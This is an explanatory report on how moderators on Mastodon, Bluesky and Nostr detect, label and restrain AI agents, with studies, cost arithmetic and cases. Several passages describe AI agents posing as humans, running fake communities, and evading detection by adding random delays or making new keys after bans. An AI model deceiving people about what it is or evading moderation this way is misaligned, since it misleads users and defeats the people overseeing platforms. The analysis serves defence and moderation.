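Fediponics, a service launched in October, gives each new account a score and shares signs of trouble between servers, promising to help end sign-up bots (Fediponics, 2026). Downes (2026) thought it looked useful and reported that it came well recommended, but had not tried it. The company advertised that anyone could read its scoring code, but Downes found that its public code page seemed to have disappeared. Neither the launch post nor Downes gives an error rate, which a moderator would most need to know before letting the service refuse people.

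*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) studied an easier task than finding agents that pose as people. It tested whether a language model small enough to run on a volunteer's server could tell which Mastodon posts came from bots. The study used 219,577 public posts collected from 50 servers between March and June 2023. Each server's model learned from only 128 labelled posts, because a volunteer could not be expected to label thousands.

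Zia and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that came from bots with the share of bots' posts that the model caught, and macro-F1 averages this with the same score for people's posts. A perfect model gets 1. About 19% of the posts in the sample came from bots, so a model that labelled every post human would get roughly 0.45 on the whole sample. Models that each server trained alone averaged 0.69. When servers with similar content trained together by exchanging the models' internal settings, without sharing the labelled posts, the average rose to 0.73.

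So cooperation helped a little, but the result was still far from reliable. It is also weak evidence about hidden agents, because the researchers identified bot posts by the bot flag, and so sampled only bots that had declared themselves. A declared bot from 2023 that posts train times makes no effort to sound human, unlike an agent in 2026 that is trying to pass as a person. The test also used posts, which moderators see only after they have let an account in. Of the 50 servers, 13 had rules against bots but, rather discouragingly, all 13 carried posts from accounts openly marked as bots.

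Detectors trained on bad labels perform worse. For a separate task, spotting harmful posts, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate moderators who make mistakes or disagree with one another, and the average score fell by nearly 13%. Moderators who are unsure which of their applicants were AI would be training a detector on similarly faulty labels.

Newer and larger models may do better, but the evidence from Mastodon does not yet show how much. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Disinformation on Mastodon*, Khaialiev (2025) gave the same suspicious posts to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four agreed on most posts, but they could easily share a mistake. Khaialiev had no independent record of which posts were disinformation, so the thesis measures agreement and gives no error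 rate. It also looked for false content, which people and agents both write, rather than agents themselves. Khaialiev intended the system to rank posts for a human moderator, who would still make the decision.

### Sending people's posts to an AI company

In May 2026 a dispute broke out over AI-assisted moderation after the developer of PieFed, a program for running Reddit-like forums on the fediverse, discovered that some popular servers were sending users' comment histories to OpenAI without telling them. According to PieFed's *AI-assisted moderation in the fediverse is happening. Now what?*, a script uploaded hundreds of a person's comments and prompted the model to look for signs of a particular political ideology. The model returned several pages, in one case concluding that the person was clearly aligned with that ideology. The developer apparently found out through an accidental leak,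 and did not name the servers, to avoid a pile-on.

Those moderators were looking for people with certain opinions, not agents. But the method would work just as well for finding agents, since a long posting history reveals more than a two-sentence application. The same objections would also apply. PieFed's developer asked whether a model told to find grounds for a ban would answer differently from one told to evaluate the person fairly. This is a serious concern about accuracy, because asking a model for evidence of something encourages it to find some. Other questions concerned European privacy law, how long moderators keep the reports, whether users can see or delete them, and whether OpenAI trains on the comments.

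The people who replied were almost all hostile. One said they would block every server that exposed their posts to a language model. Another disliked the idea in general but thought it much worse to send posts to an outside company than to a model the server ran itself. Nine comments under a blog post don't measure opinion across the fediverse, and someone whose server is overwhelmed by spam might disagree.

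Federation makes consent especially difficult. A server holds copies of posts by people who belong to other servers and never agreed to its rules, so its moderators can share posts by people who don't know the server exists. The approach Zia and colleagues tested avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require sending posts to an outside company. Either way, it would be reasonable for moderators to at least disclose that they use AI to judge people, since they expect agents to disclose what they are.

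### When 200 agents and 20 people apply

Suppose a server receives 220 applications in a week, 200 from agents and 20 from people. Its filter catches 90% of the agents and wrongly refuses 5% of the people. These rates are invented, but they would be fairly good for a judgement based on a few sentences.

The filter rejects 180 agents and admits 20. It admits 19 people and rejects one. The server therefore has 39 new members, and slightly more than half are agents, even though the filter classified nine in ten applicants correctly. Now suppose ten times as many agents apply and everything else stays the same.

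| | 200 agents and 20 people | 2,000 agents and 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Agents let in | 20 | 200 |
| People let in | 19 | 19 |
| Agents refused | 180 | 1,800 |
| People refused | 1 | 1 |
| Agents as a share of new members | 51% | 91% |
| Refused applications to reread to find the one person | 181 | 1,801 |

The filter has not become any less accurate. The share of agents among new members depends on how many agents apply as well as on how good the filter is:

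share of agents = (agents × 0.10) ÷ (agents × 0.10 + people × 0.95)

An operator can add agents cheaply, while the number of people who want to join a small server stays about the same.

The filter would have to catch 99% of the agents in the second week to hold the number admitted at 20. The usual way to catch more with the same filter is to make it stricter, but then it also refuses more people. If the stricter setting wrongly refused 25% of people, it would shut out five of the 20 people applying. Reading every application by hand would hardly be practical, since at two minutes each, 220 applications take a little over seven hours and 2,020 take about 67.

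Agents can also try again. An agent with a one in ten chance of getting in on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. A person turned away without explanation may well not reapply. The moderators will probably never learn that they rejected a person by mistake, whereas an agent that posts advertisements reveals itself within hours, as mrfr did.

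This is a good reason to be lenient at sign-up and watch what new accounts do afterwards, at least where the likely harm is spam. This approach works less well against an agent that behaves pleasantly for months before pushing a product or a political line. It would also give the volunteers even more work.

A shared filter would save moderators time, but it could make a wrong refusal harder to overcome. At present, someone turned away by one server can apply to another, where a different moderator may accept the same text. If both servers use the same filter, it is likely to reject the text again. People would need a way to appeal to a human, and the servers using the filter would need to agree on who answers those appeals.

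Some servers avoid having to guess who is human by accepting new members only by invitation or by charging for membership. CoSocial, a Canadian server, charges $50 a year. Tim Bray, a member, thinks no existing spam business could afford that. Fees also put off people with little money, and invitation rules put off people who have no friends on the server. When fediversereport asked on a forum how to build a community if nobody can distinguish a person from a language model, people suggested library cards, handwritten letters and networks of people who vouch for each other. One person feared that the fediverse, after resisting identity checks for age, would end up campaigning for them to prove that users are human.

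### Accounts that get past the sign-up check

Even a perfect check on new members would miss an account that a real person opened and someone else later took over. In October 2026, hijacked Mastodon accounts began sending messages that each mentioned 30 to 40 people and contained a disguised link, which some reports connected with malicious software. In IFTAS's *“share.google” Spam* (2026), the administrator of infosec.exchange reports suspending hundreds of compromised accounts in 48 hours, only two of them on that server. The attacker had probably used stolen passwords. Again there is no sign that an AI agent was involved, but an agent could use a stolen account as easily as a script can, and would have the account's existing history and followers.

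Moderators have to be more careful with these accounts than with fake ones. Hof reports that TechHub, another server hit by the attack, could not simply ban them all because they belonged to legitimate users. To prevent takeovers, the administrator of infosec.exchange suggested scrambling the password of every account that had been inactive for six months and logging it out everywhere. A thief with the old password then cannot get in, but the owner can presumably reset it by email.

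Hof also cautions against reading too much into a bad month. Automated attacks are much older than language models, and October's incidents had different causes.

The other gap is that an agent can write to The Wandering Shop's members from any server that lets everyone in, even though the Shop's approval queue worked well in September. On 29 October Managing Barista and Janitor (2026) described how a scammer had taken over an account that claimed to expose scammers, and asked moderators elsewhere to require approval for sign-ups, share better tools and enforce their basic rules.

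## Do Bluesky's labels make AI agents answerable?

Labels on Bluesky help people recognise and avoid AI agents, but they do little to make anyone answer for what an agent does. The label for automated accounts is voluntary and does not name the operator. The company behind Bluesky has much stronger powers than labelling, including removing an account from the network's main app, and an agent can't escape most of them just by moving to another host.

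### Who can act against an account

Suppose Ines's agent had also posted its false claim about the exchange on Bluesky. The exchange could ask the agent's account host to take the account down, since the host stores the posts and checks the login. But an account can move its data to a new host, so Bluesky chose not to rely on hosts for moderation. The account keeps the same identifier when it moves, and a public directory is updated to show its new host, so the agent can keep posting.

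A relay could drop the agent's posts from the stream that apps read. Bluesky wants relays to deal with network abuse and illegal material and to leave most other decisions to the apps. Bluesky's own app can remove a post or an account from view for all its users. The app also has the company's labeler built in, and users can't remove it. Depending on the label, the app hides a post, covers it with a warning or shows a small badge. Users can change how the app treats many labels, and they can add independent labelers.

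Bluesky also runs labelers for five countries. Each one applies automatically to anyone who connects from that country, and users can't adjust it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 labels from the labelers for Germany, Turkey and Brazil, and none from the ones for India and Russia. Bluesky could therefore comply with a German order by hiding Ines's agent in Germany, while people elsewhere could still read it.

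Users can also block the agent themselves. According to AT Protocol's *Why are blocks on Bluesky public?*, a blocked account can't follow or mention the person who blocked it, or like or reply to their posts. Users can also subscribe to blocklists that others maintain.

| Action | Who decides | Whom it affects | If the agent moves to another host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown by the host | The agent's host, often Bluesky | Everyone, while the agent stays there | The agent can post again |
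| Takedown or hiding by the app | The company that runs the app | All users of that app | Still applies |
| Default label | Bluesky, in its own app | All users of the app, subject to their settings | Still applies |
| Optional label | An independent labeler | Its subscribers | Still applies |
| Block | A user, or whoever maintains a list | That user, or the list's subscribers | Still applies |

Labels and blocks survive an account's move to a new host because they refer to the account's identifier. Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* adds that labelers sign and distribute their labels separately from the account's data, so the new host cannot delete them.

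Bluesky can ban accounts on hosts it does not run. *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes a trap set by Post-X Society, a Dutch group, which opened an account host with open registration, the kind that the propaganda operation Portal Kombat looks for. In two months 223 fake accounts signed up, with the rate rising from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November. Nothing suggests that they were AI agents. None of them posted, but they followed an average of 36 accounts each, including a fake Texas senator and a self-described expert in recovering cryptocurrency, which made those accounts look more popular. By late November, Bluesky had banned 167 of the 223.

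Opening a new account is a more effective way to escape labels and blocks than moving the old one, because a new identifier has none. Bluesky forbids opening a new account after a ban. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counted 14,659 permanent removals for ban evasion, a figure that excludes evasion it didn't detect.

An agent can also look for readers in another app. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply only to its own service, and the operators of other apps on the protocol write their own rules, which are not always laxer. Blacksky, a community for Black users on the same protocol, for example, lists "excessive posting or automated content" as spam.

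### What the company's moderation catches

Bluesky's labeler publishes its decisions, so outsiders can check its work in ways that X or Facebook would not allow. Singh and colleagues collected the 18.3 million labels it issued in 2025. For about 10.7 million labels on posts, they could also retrieve the post and compare its timestamp with the label's. They assumed that software applied the labels that appeared within seconds, and that people were involved in those that took hours or days. Bluesky's own report mostly supports this assumption and puts the automated share of labels at 95%.

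The median delay was 5.5 seconds for pornography and 1.7 seconds for spam. Human moderators apply the labels "rude", "threat" and "intolerant", which had median delays of 8.4, 10.8 and 13 days. Takedowns of posts took about eight and a half hours. A few large batches of spam may have strongly affected that figure, since only about 31,000 of some 210,500 removed posts were unique. If it's roughly right for Ines's agent, the false bankruptcy claim would stay up for most of a working day, which is a long time for traders.

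The 95% figure has little to do with agents. Bluesky sends every image and video to an outside company, Hive, whose software scores what each one probably contains. Fixed rules then turn high scores into labels. In the version Bluesky published in 2024, for example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. Labels for adult or suggestive material made up about 86% of all labels in 2025. This system does not score an agent's text-only posts.

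To test the labels' accuracy, Singh and colleagues read 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They also read 1,000 posts chosen at random and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of those 27, or 22%, but with so few harmful posts in the sample, the true share of harmful posts that it labels could easily be between about 10% and 40%. It had labelled six of the ten posts of the kinds that software handles and none of the 17 that would have needed a human moderator, which is about what one would expect if moderators read only what users report.

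The accuracy test left out the spam label, which is probably the one an agent is most likely to get. About 99% of spam labels on posts were on replies, so an agent that answers people's questions is more likely to get one than an agent that only posts its own updates. When Bluesky withdrew a mistaken spam label, it typically did so more than six weeks after the post appeared, although some of that time may have passed before anyone complained.

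Bluesky removed about 2.08 million accounts in 2025 and put another 370,140 under a temporary label called "needs-review", which its software applies to suspected bulk abuse until moderators can look. According to *Bluesky Shadowban*, a post by Agent Sky, a company that sells a tool for gaining followers, the label hides an account's replies and mentions from people who don't follow it, and most such labels expire after seven days. This is a sensible way to slow down a suspicious agent without banning it. But if Agent Sky is right, the account holder can't see the label in normal use, so an honest operator wouldn't know there was anything to fix.

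### The voluntary automation label

None of the labels that Singh and colleagues list marks an account as an AI agent. In March 2026, version 1.119 of Bluesky's app let account holders label their own accounts as automated, according to Bluesky Directory (2026), a newsletter about the network. The label appears on the profile and on posts. An agent called Central had already written the labels "ai-agent" and "automated" into its public profile data, but the app did not display them, according to astral100.

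Much of what is known about how the label works in practice comes from astral100, an AI agent that runs on Claude, carries the label and names its operator. It is also developing its own labeler, so it has an interest in arguing that voluntary labels aren't enough, and it discloses this interest.

Bluesky's rules on authenticity predate the label and do not require automated accounts to use it. X's rules are stricter, at least as written. X's *About automated account labels* requires automated accounts to display a label and stay connected to a human-run account, which the label publicly identifies. The human-run account may still be pseudonymous, but people can send complaints to it. Reddit is introducing a standard "App" label, and according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), it also plans to check that other users are human without requiring them to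 disclose their identity.

In May 2026, astral100 reported that roughly 59% of the agents it had tracked used Bluesky's label. It did not say how many agents it had tracked or how it had found them. Labelled agents are much easier to find than unlabelled ones, so the share among all agents is probably lower. For example, if astral100 had tracked 100 agents and missed another 100 that had no label, the true figure would be just under 30%.

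Some of the unlabelled agents disclosed that they were automated. ComradeClaw, which posts about workers' cooperatives, described itself in its profile as an autonomous bot but did not set the label. Anyone who read the profile would know it was a bot, but an app that filters by label would let its posts through.

Soon after the launch, a Bluesky user called surfdude29 asked several undisclosed bot accounts to add the label. astral100 reports that Askew-AI complied within hours, but Promptslinger and alexavee.me did nothing. Three accounts are far too few to give a compliance rate, and the two that did nothing may not have refused on purpose, since the owner of an automated account might never read its messages.

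### Clues in public posting records

Anyone can download an account's complete public record on the AT Protocol, including its posts, likes and follows, with the time of each. surfdude29 did this for the two accounts that had not added the label.

The account Promptslinger posted about 142 times a day, almost always in reply to someone. In 58% of 3,265 posts, it liked a post, followed the author and replied, all within the same second, which nobody does by hand. The other signs of automation that astral100 lists are weaker. The account went silent for six hours at the same time every day, but a person's account could do the same while they slept, and plenty of people write "tbh" as often as it did.

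The Bluesky account Alexavee.me claimed to be a woman named Alexandra Vitenberg and used progressive political hashtags to reach more than 5,000 followers. Many of its posts came six to ten seconds after the start of a minute, as they would if a timer started a language model on the minute and the model took a few seconds to write. Posts at exactly zero seconds were also seven times as common as chance would predict, though an ordinary scheduling tool could cause that. The 48 posts between two and four in the morning are weak evidence, because the account posted 37 times a day. The account also gave inconsistent details of its life story across more than ten posts, and it spent three months only liking and following before its first post. Together, this evidence makes automation very likely, but it doesn't show who was behind the account.

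Bluesky had not acted against either account when astral100 wrote about them in early April. The company could run the same checks on every account and would probably catch many careless operators, but a careful one could defeat the timing checks by adding a random delay to each action. Singh and colleagues also had to discard posts whose creation times were plainly wrong, so the recorded times aren't fully reliable.

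Other people are using the same open data. Post-X Society's *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026) traced more than 100 accounts that had never posted but had given thousands of likes to help players of the game Wolvesville earn a badge. In October 2026, a research centre at Indiana University released Botometer Blue, which gives each Bluesky account a score for signs of automation and another for how closely its recent posts resemble those of AI bots. The Observatory on Social Media's *New OSoMe tools* (2026) cautions that the scores are signals and don't establish whether an account is a bot.

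Independent labelers can publish such suspicions as visible labels. Skywatch Blue, for example, has a label called "Fully Automated Luxury Reply Guy". The labeler had about 7,859 subscribers when astral100 looked, fewer than one in 5,000 registered Bluesky users. Another service, aimod.social, shut down its labeler because of false positives.

These methods also work on people. In *The Cost of Comprehension*, astral100 admits that the labeler it is designing is a surveillance tool, because a person's posting times reveal when they sleep and their replies reveal whom they care about. The data is already public, but running a service that analyses everyone is different from leaving the data open to analysis. Running these checks only on reported accounts would be better, even though it would miss some agents.

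### Amebo and Curation Lab

Amebo was a clearly labelled agent that answered questions about ATmosphereConf, a March 2026 conference for AT Protocol developers. It ran on Claude, and anyone could read its code. Bluesky suspended it overnight on its first day without giving a reason, according to astral100. Its creator appealed, got no response and had to open a backup account. Bluesky eventually restored the original account.

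For astral100, this is evidence that Bluesky punishes openness, because labelled bots are easier for its moderation systems to detect. One suspension doesn't establish that. A new account that quickly answers many strangers can look like spam with or without a label, and Bluesky never explained its decision. astral100 mentions the Dead Internet Collective, which runs 82 openly declared AI accounts, but reports no action against any of them. Even if Bluesky did suspend them, the label might not be the reason, since its safety team has warned that running several accounts for the same purpose can lead to immediate suspension.

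Still, being open did not protect Amebo's creator or get them a quick answer. Bluesky promises in its transparency report that a human reviews every appeal, but that is little use to someone who never hears the result. This may be improving. *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* (Campbell, 2026) describes a test feature that helps users track reports and strikes, the marks that Bluesky records against an account for breaking its rules.

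Curation Lab had the label but was still a nuisance. It searched for art hashtags and posted a critique every two minutes, publishing each one twice. The critiques followed a template of praise and a minor suggestion, such as that the lighting in Gisèle Freund's portrait of Frida Kahlo "could be more dramatic." After 1,249 posts it had 12 followers. Its website sold access passes for a collection of NFTs (digital collectibles on a blockchain), and astral100 concluded that the critiques were meant to support those sales.

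The label was accurate, and an artist who saw it could filter out automated accounts. But it didn't show that Curation Lab had something to sell. A more detailed label might help a little, although an operator who wants to conceal a sales pitch won't choose an "advertising" label.

Rules about conduct are more useful here. Bluesky's guidelines already ban undisclosed advertising and spam that disrupts normal conversation, whether a person or an agent posts it. Paul Frazee, Bluesky's chief technology officer, has suggested that AI bots should never reply unprompted, which is close to Hachyderm's rule for bots. Moderators could use the public record to check whether an agent followed this rule, without knowing the agent's purpose. The rule would have stopped most of what made Curation Lab annoying.

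### The mass blocking of Attie

Bluesky users made their largest known attempt to keep an agent away from them when the company introduced its own AI product. At the same conference in March 2026, it announced Attie, an assistant that runs on Claude and builds custom feeds from plain-language requests (Nighthaven, 2026, *When the Agents Showed Up*). Within days, 125,000 users had blocked Attie's account, 83 times as many as followed it, according to beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. ForkLog's *Bluesky's AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks* later put the number at about 141,000, more than for any other account except that of JD Vance, the US vice president.

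In *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, Tangermann (2026) interpreted the backlash as the view of what appeared to be the vast majority of users. The 141,000 blocks can't establish that, since they equal about 0.3% of registered accounts, though many of those accounts are inactive. Blocking is also common on Bluesky. *Self-moderation in the Decentralized Era* analysed more than 100 million blocking actions by nearly two million users over three months, an average of more than 50 per user.

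Some people may not have chosen to block Attie themselves. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) argues that many of the blocks came from shared lists with names such as "AI Slop Blocklist", whose maintainers added Attie within hours of the announcement. It doesn't show how many. Attie was open only to conference attendees at the time, so hardly any of the people who blocked it can have tried it. Blocking it may still have been reasonable, because someone who wants no AI accounts in their replies doesn't need to test each one.

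The blocks kept Attie's account away from those users but had no effect on the assistant, which Bluesky continued to develop. In October, heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reported that Attie could now do more than build feeds, and that the company was promoting it on X instead of to its own users. The backlash may have made Bluesky more cautious about advertising Attie, but the company didn't withdraw it.

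People who run feeds can also keep agents out. During the conference, 83 AI bots from a project called deadpost.ai flooded a feed about the event, often with reasonable posts about open science. Someone proposed limiting the feed to registered subscribers. By the third day, the bots accounted for only 27 of its 442 posts, although Nighthaven couldn't tell whether they were being filtered out or posting less.

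### Would penalties change the incentive?

astral100 proposes penalties for automated accounts that don't label themselves, such as showing their posts to fewer people, sending them for mandatory review or flagging them publicly. At the moment an operator risks nothing just by leaving the label off. Whether a penalty would change this depends on what the account is worth to its operator and how much of that value the label would destroy.

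Take the simplest penalty, which is removing the account. Let V be the account's value, and L the value it loses through labelling, because some people filter out or block labelled accounts. Let p be the chance that Bluesky catches and removes the account if it has no label, and q the chance that Bluesky wrongly removes it even with one. An operator who cares only about money will use the label when

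(1 − q) × (V − L) > (1 − p) × V

Suppose an account is worth $300 and labelling it would reduce that by $100. If Bluesky never removes labelled accounts by mistake, labelling pays once the chance of an unlabelled account being caught exceeds one in three. If Bluesky wrongly removes one labelled account in ten, that chance must exceed 40%. Mistakes like the suspension of Amebo therefore make it harder to persuade other operators to label their accounts. Handling appeals quickly would encourage labelling as much as better detection would.

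Some accounts would be worthless with an honest label. Fake followers are one example, because followers marked as bots don't make an account look popular. Another is a group of unlabelled accounts that a Bluesky user called sour-life documented in May 2026. They posed as ordinary people and chatted to each other about hiking, nursing shifts and raising children. One of them, "Ian P. Pines", sold AI-generated books on Amazon, and astral100 thinks the rest were there to make him seem part of a community. For accounts like these, L equals V and the left side of the formula is zero, so the threat of removal won't persuade the operator to label them unless detection is certain. Removing them is still worthwhile because it protects the people they would have fooled, and Bluesky already bans fake accounts that deceive others about who is behind them.

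Penalties would therefore mainly affect operators like ComradeClaw's, whose accounts would keep most of their value even if labeled. That would help people who want to filter out agents, but it would do little about the worst agents.

A penalty would also catch some people by mistake. Someone who schedules posts in advance will have suspiciously regular timing, and it's unclear whether a person who approves AI-drafted replies is running an automated account. Bluesky would need to define automation much more carefully than it has. It could reasonably start with its strike system, which escalates from warnings for minor violations to suspensions and bans. The first warning could be a request to add the label, like surfdude29's but with the company's authority behind it. If the operator ignored it, Bluesky could reduce the account's reach, with a human deciding any appeal.

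A stronger penalty would also apply to any new account the operator opens, but Bluesky would have to know who the operator is. The automation label doesn't identify the operator, although developers have proposed a separate disclosure record that would. For now, legal action is more promising. In 2025 Bluesky received 968 requests for user records, including subpoenas and search warrants, and complied with the 906 it considered valid. If Bluesky hosted the account of Ines's agent, a court order might produce an email address and login records. If the account were on someone else's host, that host would probably have those details, and the exchange would first have to find out who runs it.

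## Who can restrict an agent on a peer-to-peer network such as Nostr?

On Nostr, any relay can refuse to carry an agent's posts and any reader can ignore them, but nobody can remove the agent from the network. Nostr has no equivalent of Bluesky's main app, where one company can hide an account from most users.

### What happens when a relay bans an agent

A Nostr account is just a pair of keys, and the rules for using it are in *NIP-01*. NIPs ("Nostr Implementation Possibilities") are documents in which developers describe features that others can adopt. There are more than 100, and only NIP-01 is mandatory. In *Artio*, a thesis on how people use Nostr in practice, Kaiser (2026) found that violations of the specifications are common, so a safeguard described in a NIP may be missing or broken on a particular relay.

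To publish a post, the app puts the text, the public key, the time and a few other details through a hash function, which turns them into a long number that serves as the post's ID. The app then signs the ID with the private key. Changing even one letter of the post changes the ID, so a relay can't alter the post without invalidating the signature. But a relay can refuse to store the post, in which case it sends back a short reason, such as "blocked: you are banned from posting here".

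If one relay bans an agent for harassing people, the agent can still send its posts to other relays. Nostr's home page, *An open social protocol with a chance of working*, has a demonstration in which someone sends one post to three relays. One refuses it because the sender isn't a paying member, but the other two accept it, and readers can fetch it from either.

The agent doesn't have to lose its followers either, because an account can publish a signed list of the relays it uses, and followers' apps check that list for changes. If too many relays ban the key, the operator can make a new one for free. The new key has no followers, which is a real loss for an agent that has spent a year building an audience, but almost no loss for one that sends unwanted replies to strangers.

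Relay bans reduce an agent's reach. According to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), two Nostr users can communicate only if they have at least one relay in common, so an agent left with a few obscure relays will be cut off from many users.

The operator can still switch off the agent's program, but a thief who has copied the agent's private key can keep posting under its name. Nostr has no settled way to replace a stolen key.

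### How many relays would have to agree?

Removing a post from Nostr would require many relays to act. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected 17.8 million posts from July to December 2023 across 712 relays. The average post was on 34.6 relays. When they simulated the loss of the 30 relays with the most posts or users, more than 90% of posts were still available.

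Suppose a post is on 35 relays and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting it. The chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − 0.9^35, or about 97%. If each relay had a 99% chance, the post would still survive about 30% of the time. One surviving copy is enough, because anyone can send it to more relays and the signature will still be valid. Real relays don't decide independently, and most would probably agree about plainly illegal material. The figure of 35 relays is also an average, and about 7% of posts were on only one.

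Nostr is not very concentrated by other measures. A quarter of the relays each held more than 5% of all posts, and no country or network provider hosted more than 25% of the relays. A government or hosting company could therefore shut down some of an agent's relays, but probably not all.

Relays are more vulnerable to a lack of money. Wei and Tyson estimated that donations could not cover the running costs of 95% of the free relays, and found that a fifth of all relays were offline for more than 40% of the time they were monitored. If many free relays closed or began to charge, an agent would have fewer places to post for free.

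These figures are three years old, and Kaiser describes rapid growth since. There is much less evidence about spam. Wei and Tyson counted about 1.56 million keys that had posted, but one operator can create thousands of keys, so we can't tell from that count how many people or agents were behind them.

### Admission rules and proof of work

Relays can make posting more expensive or difficult. Nostr's *NIP-11* lets each relay publish its conditions. In its two real examples, nostr.wine charges 18,888 satoshis once and nostr.land charges 4,000 satoshis every 30 days. (A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin.) According to *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025), the main purpose of such fees is to keep out fake accounts. But only 87 of the 712 relays in Wei and Tyson's data charged users, so an agent's operator who doesn't want to pay has plenty of alternatives.

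Other relays admit only members. Nostr's *NIP-43* describes invitation codes and a way to announce that a relay has removed somebody. Pyramid, relay software by Nostr's pseudonymous creator fiatjaf, makes each member responsible for everyone they invite and everyone those people invite. If a member lets in a hundred spamming agents, the administrator can remove that whole branch of invitations at once. This is a good defence when anyone can create keys for free, though it can also remove innocent people on the same branch.

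Proof of work makes the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each post. Under Nostr's *NIP-13*, a relay can require a post's ID to begin with a certain number of zeros in binary. The ID is a hash of the post, so the app adds a counter to the post and keeps changing it until the ID has enough zeros. A requirement of d zeros takes about 2^d attempts on average, while the relay can check the answer in one step. The programming library nostr-core describes 8 to 16 zeros as typical, but the sample settings in NIP-11 require 30.

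A sender can also pay someone else to do the work without handing over the private key, because the ID doesn't depend on the signature. This helps people with slow phones, but the operator of a thousand agents can buy the same service.

### Reports, bot fields and mute lists

Under Nostr's *NIP-56*, anyone can publish a signed report that an account or post is, for example, spam, illegal or an impersonation. An app might blur an account's pictures once three of the reader's friends have reported it for nudity. *NIP-56* advises relays not to act on reports automatically, because they are easy to game. For example, a thousand agents could all report the same honest newcomer. Relay administrators can still use reports from moderators they trust.

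In June 2025 Static Drifter (2025), a Nostr user, complained that an account with 128 separate spam reports was still on the relay damus.io, which didn't support reports. Static Drifter couldn't find the account's posts on any other relay. Other relays may have dropped the account, or the spammer may never have used them.

Services can publish labels too. Cadenas (2024) described a moderation bot that users could ask to flag a post. Its developers expected that the bot would often choose a different label from the one the user suggested, based on OpenAI's evaluation or the developers' own judgement. This reduces the effect of malicious reports, but readers have to trust whoever runs the bot.

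The optional bot field in Nostr's *NIP-24* lets an account declare that software wrote some or all of its content. Like Mastodon's bot flag and Bluesky's label, it depends on the operator's honesty. Readers can put an agent's key on a mute list, but they have to mute the agent again if its operator creates a new key.

### Showing only accounts that trusted people trust

Web-of-trust filtering avoids this problem because a new key starts with no standing. Follow lists on Nostr are public, so an app can check which accounts a reader follows and which accounts those people follow, then hide or downgrade accounts too far from the reader in that network. OpenSats, a group that funds Nostr software, says in its overview *Web of Trust* that several popular apps offer this, including Damus and Amethyst.

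The idea is close to how Secure Scuttlebutt, an older peer-to-peer network, distributes messages. Each user's device stores messages from the accounts that user follows and passes them on to others. An agent with no followers therefore reaches nobody, even if no administrator bans it, but neither does a newcomer with no followers. Removing old messages is no easier than on Nostr, because each account is a signed list that its author can add to but can't rewrite, and followers have their own copies. Nostr began as a revision of this design, with separately signed messages and a much greater role for relays, which made it easier to reach strangers and therefore easier to spam them.

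Some filters also calculate a score for each account. The service Vertex uses a form of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. For a reader called Ben, the scores are based on a walk that starts at his account and repeatedly moves to a random account that the current one follows. Each step has, say, a 15% chance of returning to Ben's account instead. An account's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

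Suppose Ben's friend has a score of 2% and follows 200 accounts, one of which belongs to a group of a thousand agents that follow only each other. No one else the walk can reach follows any of the agents. The walk enters the group on 0.85 × 2% ÷ 200, or 0.0085%, of its steps and stays for an average of 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, steps. The whole group therefore has a score of about 0.057%, and creating more agents only divides that score further. To raise the group's score, the operator has to persuade more real people to follow the agents.

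Apps can leave this arithmetic to outside services, which can publish scores using Nostr's *NIP-85*. Each user chooses which services to rely on. A service can take mutes or reports into account, so one from someone Ben trusts could count for more than a thousand from strangers.

The table compares these costs for a newcomer and for an operator who gives a thousand agents separate keys. It uses round numbers for illustration: a bitcoin costs $100,000, each agent posts ten times a day, and the newcomer's phone makes 100,000 proof-of-work attempts a second while the operator's server makes 10 million.

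| Restraint | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to the operator of a thousand agents |
|---|---|---|
| nostr.wine's fee | About $19 once | About $19,000, or nothing on free relays |
| nostr.land's fee | About $4 a month | About $4,000 a month, or nothing on free relays |
| Invitation | Finding a member who will vouch for them | Finding willing members, who risk their own places |
| Proof of work, 16 zeros | Under a second per post | About a minute of server time a day |
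| Proof of work, 30 zeros | About three hours per post | About 12 days of server time for each day's posts |
| Reports | Possible false reports | Replacing reported keys, for free |
| Bot field | None | None if the operator leaves it off |
| Mute list | Losing a reader who mutes them by mistake | Replacing muted keys, for free |
| Web of trust | Few strangers see them until somebody follows them | Winning follows from real people |

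Proof of work alone doesn't solve the problem. If each message requires 16 leading zero bits, an agent's operator barely notices the extra work. At 30 bits the operator needs about 13 servers, but someone with an ordinary phone has to wait three hours to send one message.

Web of trust is probably the best of these defences against large numbers of agents, though it disadvantages newcomers most. Having no spam filter can also be bad for newcomers, because users then tend to look only at accounts they already follow, according to *proof of burn*, a proposal to make senders pay for attention. A sensible compromise would be to put unknown accounts in a separate folder, where readers can occasionally look for new people.

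### The agents known to be on Nostr

Public information about agents on Nostr consists mostly of announcements and scattered posts. There is no reliable count of agents and little evidence of how relays treat them.

The clearest example is Clawstr, a social network for AI agents that launched in early 2026. Gleason's *Clawstr* presents it as a decentralised alternative to Moltbook, another social network for agents. Clawstr's instruction file for agents includes the promise "Censorship impossible". This is roughly true of the network as a whole, but any single relay can still refuse an agent.

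Some of the conversations suggest that nobody was checking the agents' posts. When another account greeted a newcomer on Clawstr, forgemaster joined in with what looks like its own planning, including "I need to respond with a concise, opinionated reply". This was harmless, but the same fault could expose something private. Remora calls itself an "Autonomous Nostr Agent", so readers can at least tell from the name that it is software, though not who runs it.

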